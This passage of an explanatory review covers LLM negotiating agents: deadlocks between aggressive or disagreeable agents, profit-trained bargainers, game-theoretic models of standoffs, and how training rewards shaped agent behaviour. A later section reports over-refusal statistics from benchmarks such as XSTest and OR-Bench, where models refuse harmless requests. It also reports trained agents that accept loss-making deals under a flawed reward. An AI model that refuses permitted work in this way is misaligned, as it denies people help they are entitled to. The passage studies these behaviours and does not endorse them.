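Nearly all the agreements came in the first round. With traffic facts, negotiations between two aggressive agents lasted 3.77 rounds on average. Since each of the 92 failures lasted five rounds, the 43 agreements must have averaged about 1.1, and at most six of them came after the first round. The same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.1 rounds per agreement in the other three pairings. If the first two claims were incompatible, further bargaining seldom led to an agreement.

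Two aggressive agents also agreed less often when both sides had equal traffic, in 1 of 15 negotiations compared with 42 of 120 when traffic was unequal. Unequal traffic may give the smaller side a reason to ask for less.

Fair agents sometimes gave up too much. Zhou and colleagues counted a deal as efficient if the two sides together claimed more than 80% of the road. Pairs of fair agents reached agreement in 99.26% of their negotiations, but only 72.59% of the negotiations ended in an efficient deal. Pairs of aggressive agents reached 43 agreements, of which 42 were efficient, but those 42 made up just 31% of all their negotiations. A deadlocked pair still divided the whole road at 66% of its value, so a fair pair that left more than about a third of the road unclaimed would have done worse than one that deadlocked.

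The experiment used one small model and didn't test pairs of agents with ordinary instructions. A fair agent tries to look after the other side, which most owners wouldn't want. The loss from hardening an ordinary agent could therefore be smaller than the drop from 99% to 32%.

### When one side's concessions raise the other's claims

Zhou and colleagues published a full record of one deadlock between two aggressive agents. The autonomous side was using 70% of the road's traffic capacity and the human-driven side was using 20%.

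| Round | Autonomous side's claim | Human-driven side's claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 115% |
| 2 | 80% | 35% | 115% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 115% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% | 115% |
| 5 | 65% | 50% | 115% |

The autonomous side conceded in every round, and the human-driven side raised its claim by the same amount. In its private notes, the human-driven side's agent called one concession a stalling tactic and wrote that it needed to show it would fight. If it had repeated its opening claim of 30%, the two claims would have been compatible in round 4.

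The deadlock hurt only the side that had raised its claims. The human-driven side got 22% of the road from the software, although it could have had 35% by claiming what was left in round 5. The autonomous side got 78%, more than it had asked for in that round. After the extra 10% discount, that 78% was worth exactly as much to it as 70% in round 4.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, looked for this kind of escalation in 1,080 negotiations with the same design. It counted an escalation whenever one agent pressured or dismissed the other and the other replied with a higher claim. This happened in all 330 negotiations that failed and in only 20 of the 750 that succeeded. The gap is partly due to timing, since most successful negotiations ended before round 2, the first round in which an agent can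 raise its claim.

Agents' responses to pressure are more informative. In negotiations that ended in agreement, an agent under pressure lowered its claim 52% of the time and raised it 42% of the time. In failed negotiations, it lowered its claim 24% of the time and raised it 67% of the time. The wording of replies differed much less, with agents answering pressure with pressure 43% of the time in successful negotiations and 42% in failed ones. Some pairs therefore argued harshly while their claims moved closer together.

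Other deadlocks got worse as they went on. In one, the two claims added up to 105% in the first round and 142% in the last.

### Disagreeable agents that won't accept

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu gave the buyer and the seller the same personality and had them bargain over consumer products in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (June 2026). They told disagreeable agents to be very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and distrustful, among other things. In a milder version, they told agents to be direct, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. The table shows how often each pair agreed, out of 100 negotiations.

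| Personality of both agents | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 71% | 26% | 60% |
| None specified | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| Direct and sceptical | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Disagreeable | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The milder wording is closer to what a company might write, and it still cut agreements by more than half for all three models. But agreement was low even without a personality, and some of these negotiations may have had no good deal available.

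Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offers in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for agents without a personality, but they hardly ever accepted an offer. Disagreeable DeepSeek agents also moved less often, in 47% of negotiations, down from 88%. The same instruction can therefore prevent agreement in different ways, and a developer who checks only whether an agent makes concessions could miss that GPT-4o agents hardly ever accept offers.

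Keluskar and colleagues made both bargainers disagreeable at once, so these results can't separate the effect of one disagreeable agent from the effect of pairing two.

### Agents trained for profit

Training an agent to maximise its own profit can also make it a hard negotiator. In May 2026, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?* with negotiations over cheap groceries. The buyer and the seller submitted sealed prices, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, but had several rounds to reach a deal.

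The researchers made agreement easy. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so both sides could always accept $2.10. Five untrained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, closed 97.5% to 100% of their deals.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, by having it bargain with itself in both roles. Its reward was its own share of the surplus, or zero if the two sides reached no deal. They compared the trained model with the untrained version on the same items and reservation prices.

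Training lowered the deal rate whether the trained model played both roles or only the seller. The deal rate fell by 4 to 16 percentage points, and the total gain fell by 4% to 14% of the available surplus, depending on the training method and what each side knew.

The 14% loss occurred when a trained seller negotiated with an untrained buyer, neither of which had been given the other's reservation price. When the researchers trained both sides with the same method, the loss was 8%. Training the buyer too therefore saved some deals, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that making a second agent aggressive lost more of them.

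Training two agents together for profit can produce a hard seller and a soft buyer. In a condition where only the buyer knew both reservation prices, two trained agents captured 83.1% of the surplus, compared with 90.0% for two untrained ones. The seller's average gain rose by 15% of the surplus, while the buyer's fell by 22% of it. The trained buyer may have learned to accept the seller's high prices.

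Training can also produce bad deals. In one published negotiation, a bag of salt was worth $6.17 to the buyer. The untrained buyer paid $5.84, while the trained buyer paid $6.50 and lost 33 cents.

The researchers also trained sellers separately against a fixed, untrained buyer. When the seller knew the buyer's reservation price, one training method reduced the deal rate by 13 percentage points and the other by 28. The method that lost more deals also pushed prices higher. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average by agreeing.

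### A trained buyer and an unyielding seller

In April 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to negotiate purchases of Amazon products (*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The model was rewarded with the share of the surplus it captured, received nothing for an impasse, and was penalized for exceeding its budget. It practiced in about 30,000 negotiations, with an untrained copy of itself as the seller.

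The researchers then tested the buyer on new products against several sellers. The unyielding seller had instructions to refuse almost every offer and hold out for the most it could get. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, which had no training for the task.

| Seller | Trained buyer's deal rate | Trained buyer's average reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 0.77 | 91.8% |
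| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.41 | 91.4% |
| Begging | 76.6% | 0.70 | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 73.2% | 0.50 | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 40.0% | 0.12 | 6.6% |

The trained buyer's deal rate fell by more than half when it met the unyielding seller. But the untrained models did far worse against that seller, with none closing more than about 8% of its deals. In this case, the tougher buyer closed many deals that ordinary models lost.

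Liu and colleagues credit the trained buyer's persuasiveness, though they didn't test what caused the difference. Some weaker models failed because the seller's pressure drove them over budget, which ended the negotiation. The untrained Qwen3-30B went over budget in 37% of its negotiations with the unyielding seller. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did, so it must have failed for another reason. Each buyer could send only six messages, which left few chances to wear down an unyielding seller.

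Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the owner's gain conflicted with the joint gain, as it usually does. The trained buyer closed 75.0% of its deals, compared with 91.4% for a GPT-5.4 buyer, but its average reward was more than twice as high (0.41 vs. 0.18). An owner would therefore prefer the trained buyer, even though more of its deals failed.

The buyer also went through a period of deadlock during training. In the first 12 rounds of updates, it learned to open with very low offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and its deal rate fell to its lowest point. It then opened slightly higher and closed more deals. After round 30 its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of its deals because it had become better at bargaining after the opening offer. A developer who stopped training in round 15 would have had an agent that bargained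 hard but lacked the skill to close deals.

### Why a bargainer might want to lose its freedom to concede

The theory of standoffs begins with *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which explains how a bargainer can gain by making itself unable to back down. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller would accept as little as $80. If the seller can prove that its agent cannot accept less than $97, the buyer must choose between a $3 gain and nothing. A buyer who cares only about money will take the $3, and the seller gains $17.

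Schelling pointed out that hiring an agent can create this kind of commitment if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. AI agents often meet only the first condition. An agent may be unable to change the limit in its prompt, but the other side can't see that limit and hears similar claims from agents that are bluffing. The limit can therefore cause an impasse without persuading the other side to concede.

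A visible commitment also fails if both sides make one. If the seller's agent can't go below $97 and the buyer's can't go above $83, there is no deal and the owners lose the whole $20 surplus. Two rational owners who could foresee this would seem to have good reason to avoid it.

Vincent Crawford explained in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) why both sides might commit anyway. In his model, they decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment, before they know how hard it will be to back down. Each hopes that its own commitment will hold and the other's won't.

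A simplified example shows the incentive. Suppose two sides are dividing $10, and a side that commits demands $8. Each commitment has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the other. If only one holds, that side gets $8 and the other gets $2. If neither holds, they split the money evenly, and if both hold, they get nothing. One side's average gain is:

| | Other side doesn't attempt a commitment | Other side attempts a commitment |
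|---|---|---|
| Doesn't attempt a commitment | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| Attempts a commitment | $6.50 | $3.75 |

Each agent earns more by attempting a commitment, whatever the other side does. Both therefore try, and a quarter of their negotiations end in an impasse. Each averages $3.75, but could have had $5.00 if both had stayed free to compromise. It is clear to both sides from the start that a good deal exists, so the failures don't come from hidden reservation prices of the kind Myerson and Satterthwaite studied.

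An agent may also be able to back down, but only at a loss, such as damage to its firm's reputation. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models two sides that can keep bargaining indefinitely and lose something by conceding. They either make compatible demands and agree immediately, or make incompatible demands and delay until someone accepts the loss from giving in. In the second case, they eventually reach a deal, but the surplus shrinks.

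### How long a standoff lasts

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a standoff as a waiting contest in which each side might be a stubborn type that never accepts less than its demand. A flexible agent can pretend to be stubborn and hope that the other side gives in first. An agent that gives in gets only what the other side's demand leaves.

Suppose the surplus is 1 and each side demands a share x greater than half. A side gets 1 − x if it gives in and x if the other side gives in, which is 2x − 1 more. Waiting delays the smaller payoff, which reduces its value by r(1 − x) per period at a discount rate of r.

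Let λ be the rate at which the other side gives in, so that λ is the chance per unit of time. The expected benefit of waiting is then λ(2x − 1). If this were larger than the cost of waiting, no flexible agent would give in yet. If it were smaller, a flexible agent would give in at once. For the contest to continue, the two must be equal:

λ(2x − 1) = r(1 − x), which gives λ = r(1 − x)/(2x − 1)

Both sides give in at this rate, so the standoff ends at a rate of 2λ and the average delay is:

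1/(2λ) = (2x − 1)/(2r(1 − x))

At a discount rate of 10% per period, if two sides each demand 60%, each gives in at a rate of 0.2 per period (0.1 × 0.4/0.2), and the average delay is 2.5 periods. If each demands 80%, the rate falls to about 0.033 (0.1 × 0.2/0.6) and the average delay rises to 15 periods, because each side has more to gain by waiting and less to lose.

These figures assume that stubborn agents are too rare to affect the average and that there is no deadline. If the negotiation ended after five periods and the agents didn't change their behaviour, 14% of the pairs demanding 60% would fail to agree, as would 72% of those demanding 80%.

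The model also implies how much of the surplus is lost to delay. Since a flexible agent does equally well by giving in at the start, its average payoff is 1 − x. Together the two sides keep 2(1 − x) of the surplus, or 80% when each demands 60% and 40% when each demands 80%. They lose the remaining 2x − 1, the amount by which their combined demands exceed the surplus.

The discount rate has no effect on this loss. When delay erodes the deal's value more slowly, each side waits longer, and the two effects cancel out. According to this model, AI agents' standoffs wouldn't be less wasteful just because the agents are fast.

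Agents that never give in cause a second loss. If a share z of agents on each side is stubborn, all the flexible ones have given in by time ln(1/z)/λ. Any pair still waiting then consists of two stubborn agents and will never agree. This happens with probability z², so 1% of negotiations fail in this way if 10% of agents are stubborn, and 25% do if half are.

Being stubborn is also less profitable than pretending to be, if the other side can't tell the difference. When half of the agents are stubborn and everyone demands 60%, a flexible agent averages 40% of the surplus and a stubborn one about 26%. Both benefit when the other side gives in, but only the flexible agent can accept the remaining 40% when the other side holds out.

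The Gemma agents in the road experiment didn't follow this model. It predicts that concessions arrive at a steady rate, so a pair still bargaining in round 2 should have a good chance of settling soon. But almost no pair settled after round 1, and some agents raised their claims when the other side conceded. The language models tested so far can lose more than the formulas predict for rational agents.

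### Why owners harden their agents anyway

Owners choose their agents' instructions before they know whom the agents will meet. Suppose two owners each choose a flexible or a hard agent for negotiations with a surplus of $10. Two flexible agents always agree and get $5 each. A hard agent takes $7 from a flexible one but misses 10% of the deals, so their averages are $6.30 and $2.70. Two hard agents split the surplus evenly, but they close only a share c of their deals. One owner's average gain is:

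| | Other owner's agent is flexible | Other owner's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is flexible | $5.00 | $2.70 |
| Own agent is hard | $6.30 | $5.00 × c |

Against a flexible agent, hardening always earns more ($6.30 instead of $5.00). Against a hard agent, it earns more only if two hard agents close more than 54% of their deals (5c > 2.7, where c is the share of deals they close).

If two hard agents close deals less often than that, their owners are in what game theorists call a game of chicken. Each owner wants to have the only hard agent, but an owner who knows that the other agent is hard does better with a flexible one. For example, if two hard agents close 30% of their deals, they average $1.50 each, while an owner who switches to a flexible agent averages $2.70.

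If two hard agents close more than 54% of their negotiations, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better by hardening whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had hardened. At a closing rate of 70%, each owner averages $3.50. Neither will switch to a flexible agent alone, because that would lower their average to $2.70. The $10 safety margins in the earlier price-limit example create the same dilemma.

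A higher closing rate between hard agents can reduce the total gain. If two hard agents would close 50% of their deals and one owner visibly hardens its agent first, the other owner does best with a flexible agent, and together they average $9.00. At 60%, both owners harden their agents and together average $6.00. Two hard agents would have to close 90% of their deals to match the $9.00 from a hard and a flexible agent.

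If these invented payoffs are roughly right, the experiments include both games of chicken and prisoner's dilemmas. Zhou and colleagues' aggressive pairs closed about 30% of their deals, and the disagreeable pairs in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment closed almost none. Both results fall below the 54% threshold, which makes them games of chicken. The jointly trained pair in *Used Car Salesbots?* captured 83% of the surplus, which would make hardening a prisoner's dilemma. A different split between hard and flexible agents would move the threshold.

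In a game of chicken, owners need to know which agents are hard in order to avoid a standoff. In an open market, they often have to choose without knowing. Suppose each agent meets opponents at random, and two hard agents close 30% of their deals. Hardening then pays until a share h of all agents is hard, where:

6.3(1 − h) + 1.5h = 5(1 − h) + 2.7h, which gives h = 1.3/2.5 = 0.52

At that point, hard and flexible agents both average about $3.80, compared with $5.00 if every agent were flexible. The market loses 24% of the surplus. No owner can recover the loss by changing their own agent, since both choices pay the same.

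The MIT competition, where entrants tended to harden their agents between rounds, offers some evidence that owners move in this direction.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) examined a similar choice with learning agents simpler than language models. Some of these agents accounted for how their moves would influence what the opponent learned. In the game of chicken, such an agent could get an ordinary opponent to yield, but two of them could end up crashing, which both wanted to avoid.

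The paper then treated the owners' choice of agents as a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing agents made the best joint outcome easier to reach than choosing moves directly. In chicken it did not, because each owner still wanted the other's agent to yield.

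## Is a missed deal the same kind of error as a needless refusal?

A negotiating agent that misses a deal because an honest offer resembles a manipulative one makes much the same mistake as a chatbot that refuses a harmless question because it sounds dangerous. Safety researchers have measured the chatbot's mistake, called over-refusal, since 2023, and negotiation tests can borrow from their methods. But the harm a refusal does, and who bears it, are different in bargaining.

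### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 similar questions that really are dangerous. A test needs both sets because a model could get a perfect score on the first by answering everything, or on the second by refusing everything.

Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) and 14% without it. A small Mistral model with no safety instructions refused fewer than 1% of the harmless questions, but it also answered even the most dangerous ones. Adding safety instructions made it safer and raised its full refusals of harmless questions to 9.6%. GPT-4 struck the best balance, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions and refusing all but one of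 the dangerous ones.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five that were meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, of which Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the hardest harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

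A later audit of 21 open-weight models found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two errors. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report these results on OR-Bench prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
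| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two papers define safety differently, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model refused toxic prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both of their figures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, so a model could also do well by answering a harmful prompt harmlessly.

The models also differ in skill. Qwen-2.5-7B made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama-3-8B, so Llama's extra refusals didn't make it safer than Qwen. A comparison between models can't show what would happen if a developer made one of them stricter.

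Over-refusal is now rare in at least some leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without the system prompt of the company's chat service. Without the prompt, the model refused none of the harmless requests and responded safely to 94.67% of the harmful ones. With it, those figures rose to 0.34% and 99.53%. The prompt therefore prevented about 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and added about three refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. These tests left out the separate filters that Anthropic runs alongside the model, which also block some harmless requests.

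A new model can reduce both errors at once. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7%. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often.

### Why refusal training spreads, and what can replace it

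Developers often teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the model then associates refusal with everything those requests have in common, including harmless wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the stock refusal sentence in the training answers is a significant cause of needless refusals, separate from the explanation that follows it.

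Similarly, if most of the manipulative offers in a negotiator's training data mention a deadline, the agent may learn to refuse any offer with a deadline. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that many needless refusals involved harmless prompts about persuasion, which is a normal part of a negotiator's work. But these benchmarks test answers to sensitive questions, so a good score doesn't show that a model will accept good offers.

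OpenAI has moved from flat refusals towards partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a question about the circuit for igniting fireworks remotely. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, gave full details when the question was worded neutrally but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

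To train this behaviour, the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplied the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a full but dangerous answer scores 1 and 0. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, so the model learns to give the general answer.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained to give partial help was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on clearly malicious ones, and more helpful overall. The method still requires judgement, and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models can switch between helping and refusing after a minor change of wording.

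### When should an agent refuse?

A chatbot that might be helping a criminal and a negotiator that might be dealing with a fraud face the same decision. Suppose an honest offer would gain the agent's owner an amount G, a manipulative one would cost the owner L, and p is the probability that a particular offer is manipulative. Accepting earns (1 − p)G − pL on average, and refusing earns nothing. The agent should therefore accept when:

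p < G/(G + L)

If G is $10 and L is $40, the agent should accept any offer that is less than 20% likely to be manipulative. If a bad deal would cost $90, the threshold falls to 10%.

For a chatbot, G is the value of a helpful answer and L is the harm from a dangerous one. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters. Because the model was better at cyberattacks, which makes misuse more harmful, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that it would block some harmless work. Developers can also loosen a filter that blocks too much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

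An agent rarely knows the exact probability for each offer, so its developer might use a filter that flags suspicious ones. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of manipulative offers and 10% of honest ones, and the agent would otherwise accept everything. The results per 1,000 offers depend on how many are manipulative:

| | 5% manipulative | 1% manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative offers blocked | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
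| Losses avoided | $1,800 | $360 |
| Honest offers blocked | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Gains given up | $950 | $990 |
| Net effect of the filter | +$850 | −$630 |

If q is the share of offers that are manipulative, the filter saves 0.9 × $40 × q per offer and gives up 0.1 × $10 × (1 − q). It breaks even when:

36q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/37, or about 2.7%

This agrees with the 20% threshold. When 5% of all offers are manipulative, the filter blocks 140 offers, of which 45 (32%) are manipulative, and the agent is right to refuse all 140. When only 1% are manipulative, the filter blocks 108 offers, of which 9 (8%) are manipulative, and the agent would do better to accept them all.

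The rate of false alarms can matter more than the rate of detection. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A negotiation filter with those rates would gain $1,465 per 1,000 offers if 5% were manipulative and $213 if 1% were. It would beat the 90% filter unless more than about 16% of offers were manipulative. But manipulative offers may be harder to detect than misuse, because honest sellers also have deadlines.

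### How a refused offer differs from a refused question

XSTest and OR-Bench count a refusal as final, although a real user could rephrase the question. In a negotiation, bargaining often continues after a refusal. A seller whose $95 offer is rejected may come back with $90, so turning down a good offer isn't an error if a better one follows. Researchers can count a missed deal only once the negotiation has ended.

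A false alarm costs less if honest sellers can make a second offer. Suppose half of the honest sellers that the filter blocks return with proof of their claims and the agent still gains $10 from each, while no manipulator can do the same. A false alarm then costs $5 on average. With 1% manipulators, the filter's net loss per 1,000 offers falls from $630 to $135. The probability of manipulation above which the agent should refuse also falls, from 20% to 5/(5 + 40), or 11%. If honest sellers leave after one refusal, this threshold stays at 20%.

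An agent can also accept an offer with a condition, much as a chatbot can give partial help. For example, the agent could agree to the price but insist on paying after delivery. If that reduces the possible loss from $40 to $5 and honest sellers agree to it, the agent can accept offers that are up to 67% likely to be manipulative.

People also adjust to a firm negotiator, whereas the prompts in a benchmark stay the same however often a model refuses. Suppose 5% of offers are manipulative when the agent has no filter, but the share falls to 1% once it has one because most manipulators go elsewhere. A developer who looks only at the current offers would calculate that the filter costs the owner $630 per 1,000 offers and remove it. The manipulators would then return, and the owner's earnings would fall from $8,870 to $7,500 per 1,000 offers.

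Honest sellers may leave too, especially if they can easily find another buyer. A fixed set of harmful prompts has a similar weakness, because attackers reword their requests when a chatbot refuses. But a firm buyer may get a lower price, while refusing doesn't usually bring a chatbot better requests.

Errors by chatbots and negotiators also differ in whom they harm. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user loses the answer, but when it helps with a harmful one, the victim is often somebody else. A negotiator's owner bears the losses from bad deals and shares the losses from missed ones with the honest counterpart.

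Suppose the honest sellers in the filter example also gain $10 from each deal. With 5% manipulators, the filter earns the owner an extra $850 per 1,000 offers but costs honest sellers $950, leaving the owner and honest sellers $100 worse off combined. Counting both sides' gains raises the acceptance threshold from 20% to 20/(20 + 40), or 33%, and the filter is then worthwhile only if more than about 5.3% of offers are manipulative. An owner who sets the threshold to maximize their own profit will therefore refuse more often than is best for the owner and honest sellers combined.

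### A test that a blanket refusal can pass

A test can also hide missed deals completely. In the game used by Sadab and colleagues, one agent holds $100 and another asks for money for a cause. The holder may donate or invest if that seems reasonable, but it is told to keep as much as possible. The requester may appeal to emotion or urgency but may not threaten or deceive. Each side has up to ten turns, and a judge model records any amount the holder promises.

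The researchers ran 1,049 of these games with 15 agents. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the best at keeping the money and gave away almost nothing. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 replies from games in which those two had kept the full $100.

This is the weak model mentioned earlier. Before training, it gave away 94.8% of its money and lost everything in 92% of its games, which lasted 2.4 turns on average. After training, it gave away 1.0% and kept the full $100 in 98% of its games. It faced only two opponents, an untrained copy of itself and a copy trained to ask for money.

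This shows that training can teach a weak model to resist requests. It doesn't show whether the model can recognise a good offer, because the game is zero-sum. The requester has nothing to sell, and every dollar it gains is a dollar the holder loses. Even an investment would count as a loss, since the game pays no return on it. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, and no missed deal could appear in the results.

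The filter example shows how misleading such a score could be in a market. The table compares three agents that each receive 1,000 offers, 50 of them manipulative:

| Agent | Result on the 50 manipulative offers | Result on all 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | −$2,000 | $7,500 |
| Uses the 90% filter | −$200 | $8,350 |
| Refuses everything | $0 | $0 |

An agent that refuses everything would rank first on a test with only manipulative offers, even though it earns nothing. A safety test with only harmful requests has the same flaw, so Röttger and colleagues included harmless questions. TERMS-Bench and the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by including some negotiations where a good deal is available and some where none is.

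Sadab and colleagues also suggest a quicker test, which records whether an agent concedes anything in response to the first request. Agents that refused more first requests tended to lose less overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73. But Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of first requests and still gave away just 10.8% of its money, because its first concessions averaged less than $5. The quick test would score such an agent too low and give the highest score to one that always refuses. In an ordinary sale, rejecting the first price is normal haggling and is weak evidence of whether the agent will eventually accept a good one.

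Training can also remove refusals by accident. Sadab and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader. As a holder, it then gave away 83.5% of its money, up from 12.4%, and its chance of conceding something on the first turn rose from 14% to 71%. The training data contained almost no refusals, which may be the cause, but the researchers didn't train a comparison model on similar data that included refusals.

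A safety test that uses harmful requests would not detect this change, because asking for a donation is harmless. A company could therefore train an agent to sell, reuse it to manage a budget, and see nothing wrong in its safety scores while the agent gave the money away.

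## How can an agent be made hard to exploit and still close good deals?

Training an agent to hold out for better terms can make it hold out for too long. Bergemann and colleagues saw this when they trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. It then bargained against GPT-4.1 during reinforcement learning, which strengthened whatever behaviour earned more reward.

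The researchers tested the models before training and after each stage, as buyers and as sellers. The opponents were GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Each test had 400 feasible and 400 infeasible negotiations, for a total of 19,200 across all tests. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Model, role and measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
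|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller, good deals closed | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller, good deals closed | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B buyer, share of surplus per deal | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer, share of surplus per deal | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 8B seller, bad deals in infeasible cases | GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| 8B seller, bad deals in infeasible cases | o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

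Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus per deal by 15 to 40 percentage points in every combination of model, role and opponent, roughly doubling it in most. It also lowered the deal rate for every model and role except the 8B buyer, which closed only 53.5% of good deals with GPT-4.1 before imitation and 69.8% after. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the lost deals, but the models' shares of the surplus fell to about where they had started.

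Imitation helped some owners and hurt others. Before training, the 14B seller closed 97.3% of its good deals with GPT-4.1 and took 39.4% of the surplus per deal, capturing about 38% of the available surplus. After imitation, sellers took between 51% and 68% of the surplus per deal, depending on the item's price. But even at 68%, a seller that closes only 49.3% of its good deals captures 34% of the available surplus, so the owner earned less. By contrast, the 8B buyer's capture rose from 12% to 28%.

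Imitation also helped with cheap items, where the zone of possible agreement is narrow. For the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to scale their offers to an item's price, but reinforcement learning undid this too.

### Why reinforcement learning brought back bad deals

A model could earn a reward of up to 1.5 points for well-formed actions and consistent offers, plus up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. It earned no surplus points if it walked away or accepted a bad deal.

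The training method had the model attempt the same negotiation eight times and compared the rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose no good deal exists, and the model walks away in six attempts and accepts a loss in two. If its actions are equally well formed each time, all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from its two mistakes. With a penalty of 1 point for a bad deal, the average reward would drop by 0.25 and the standard deviation would be 0.43. Walking away would then have an advantage of about +0.6, and accepting the loss about −1.7.

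The points for consistency didn't fix this. They penalised a model for accepting a worse offer than one it had already rejected, but not for accepting a loss.

A model could earn points for surplus by closing a deal in a feasible case, but never by walking away. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this pushed the models towards closing deals, including bad ones. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller made one bad deal in 400 infeasible cases after imitation and 26 after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller never made more than one, so the flaw in the reward did less harm to the larger model.

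The flaw explains the bad deals better than it explains the lost surplus. After reinforcement learning, the 8B buyer took 20.4% of the surplus per deal from GPT-4.1. It therefore could not have captured more than 20.4% overall, compared with 28% before that stage, so its reward for surplus must have fallen in the feasible cases. Training that rewards surplus shouldn't lower that reward, so something else probably contributed, such as the points for well-formed actions or the small scale of the experiment.

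Bergemann and colleagues propose three changes: an explicit penalty for deals that violate the reservation price, a variety of training opponents, and staged training that teaches a model to respect its reservation price before it learns to pursue surplus. They have not tested any of these changes.

### Training with a penalty for bad deals

The reward that Liu and colleagues used for their Qwen3-30B buyer comes close to the first proposal. For a completed deal, it was:

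reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The researchers kept the reward between −1 and 1. An impasse earned 0, and an offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. If the buyer's budget is $100 and the seller's cost is $80, buying at $85 earns 0.75. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $60, no deal can earn a positive reward, so the buyer does best by walking away.

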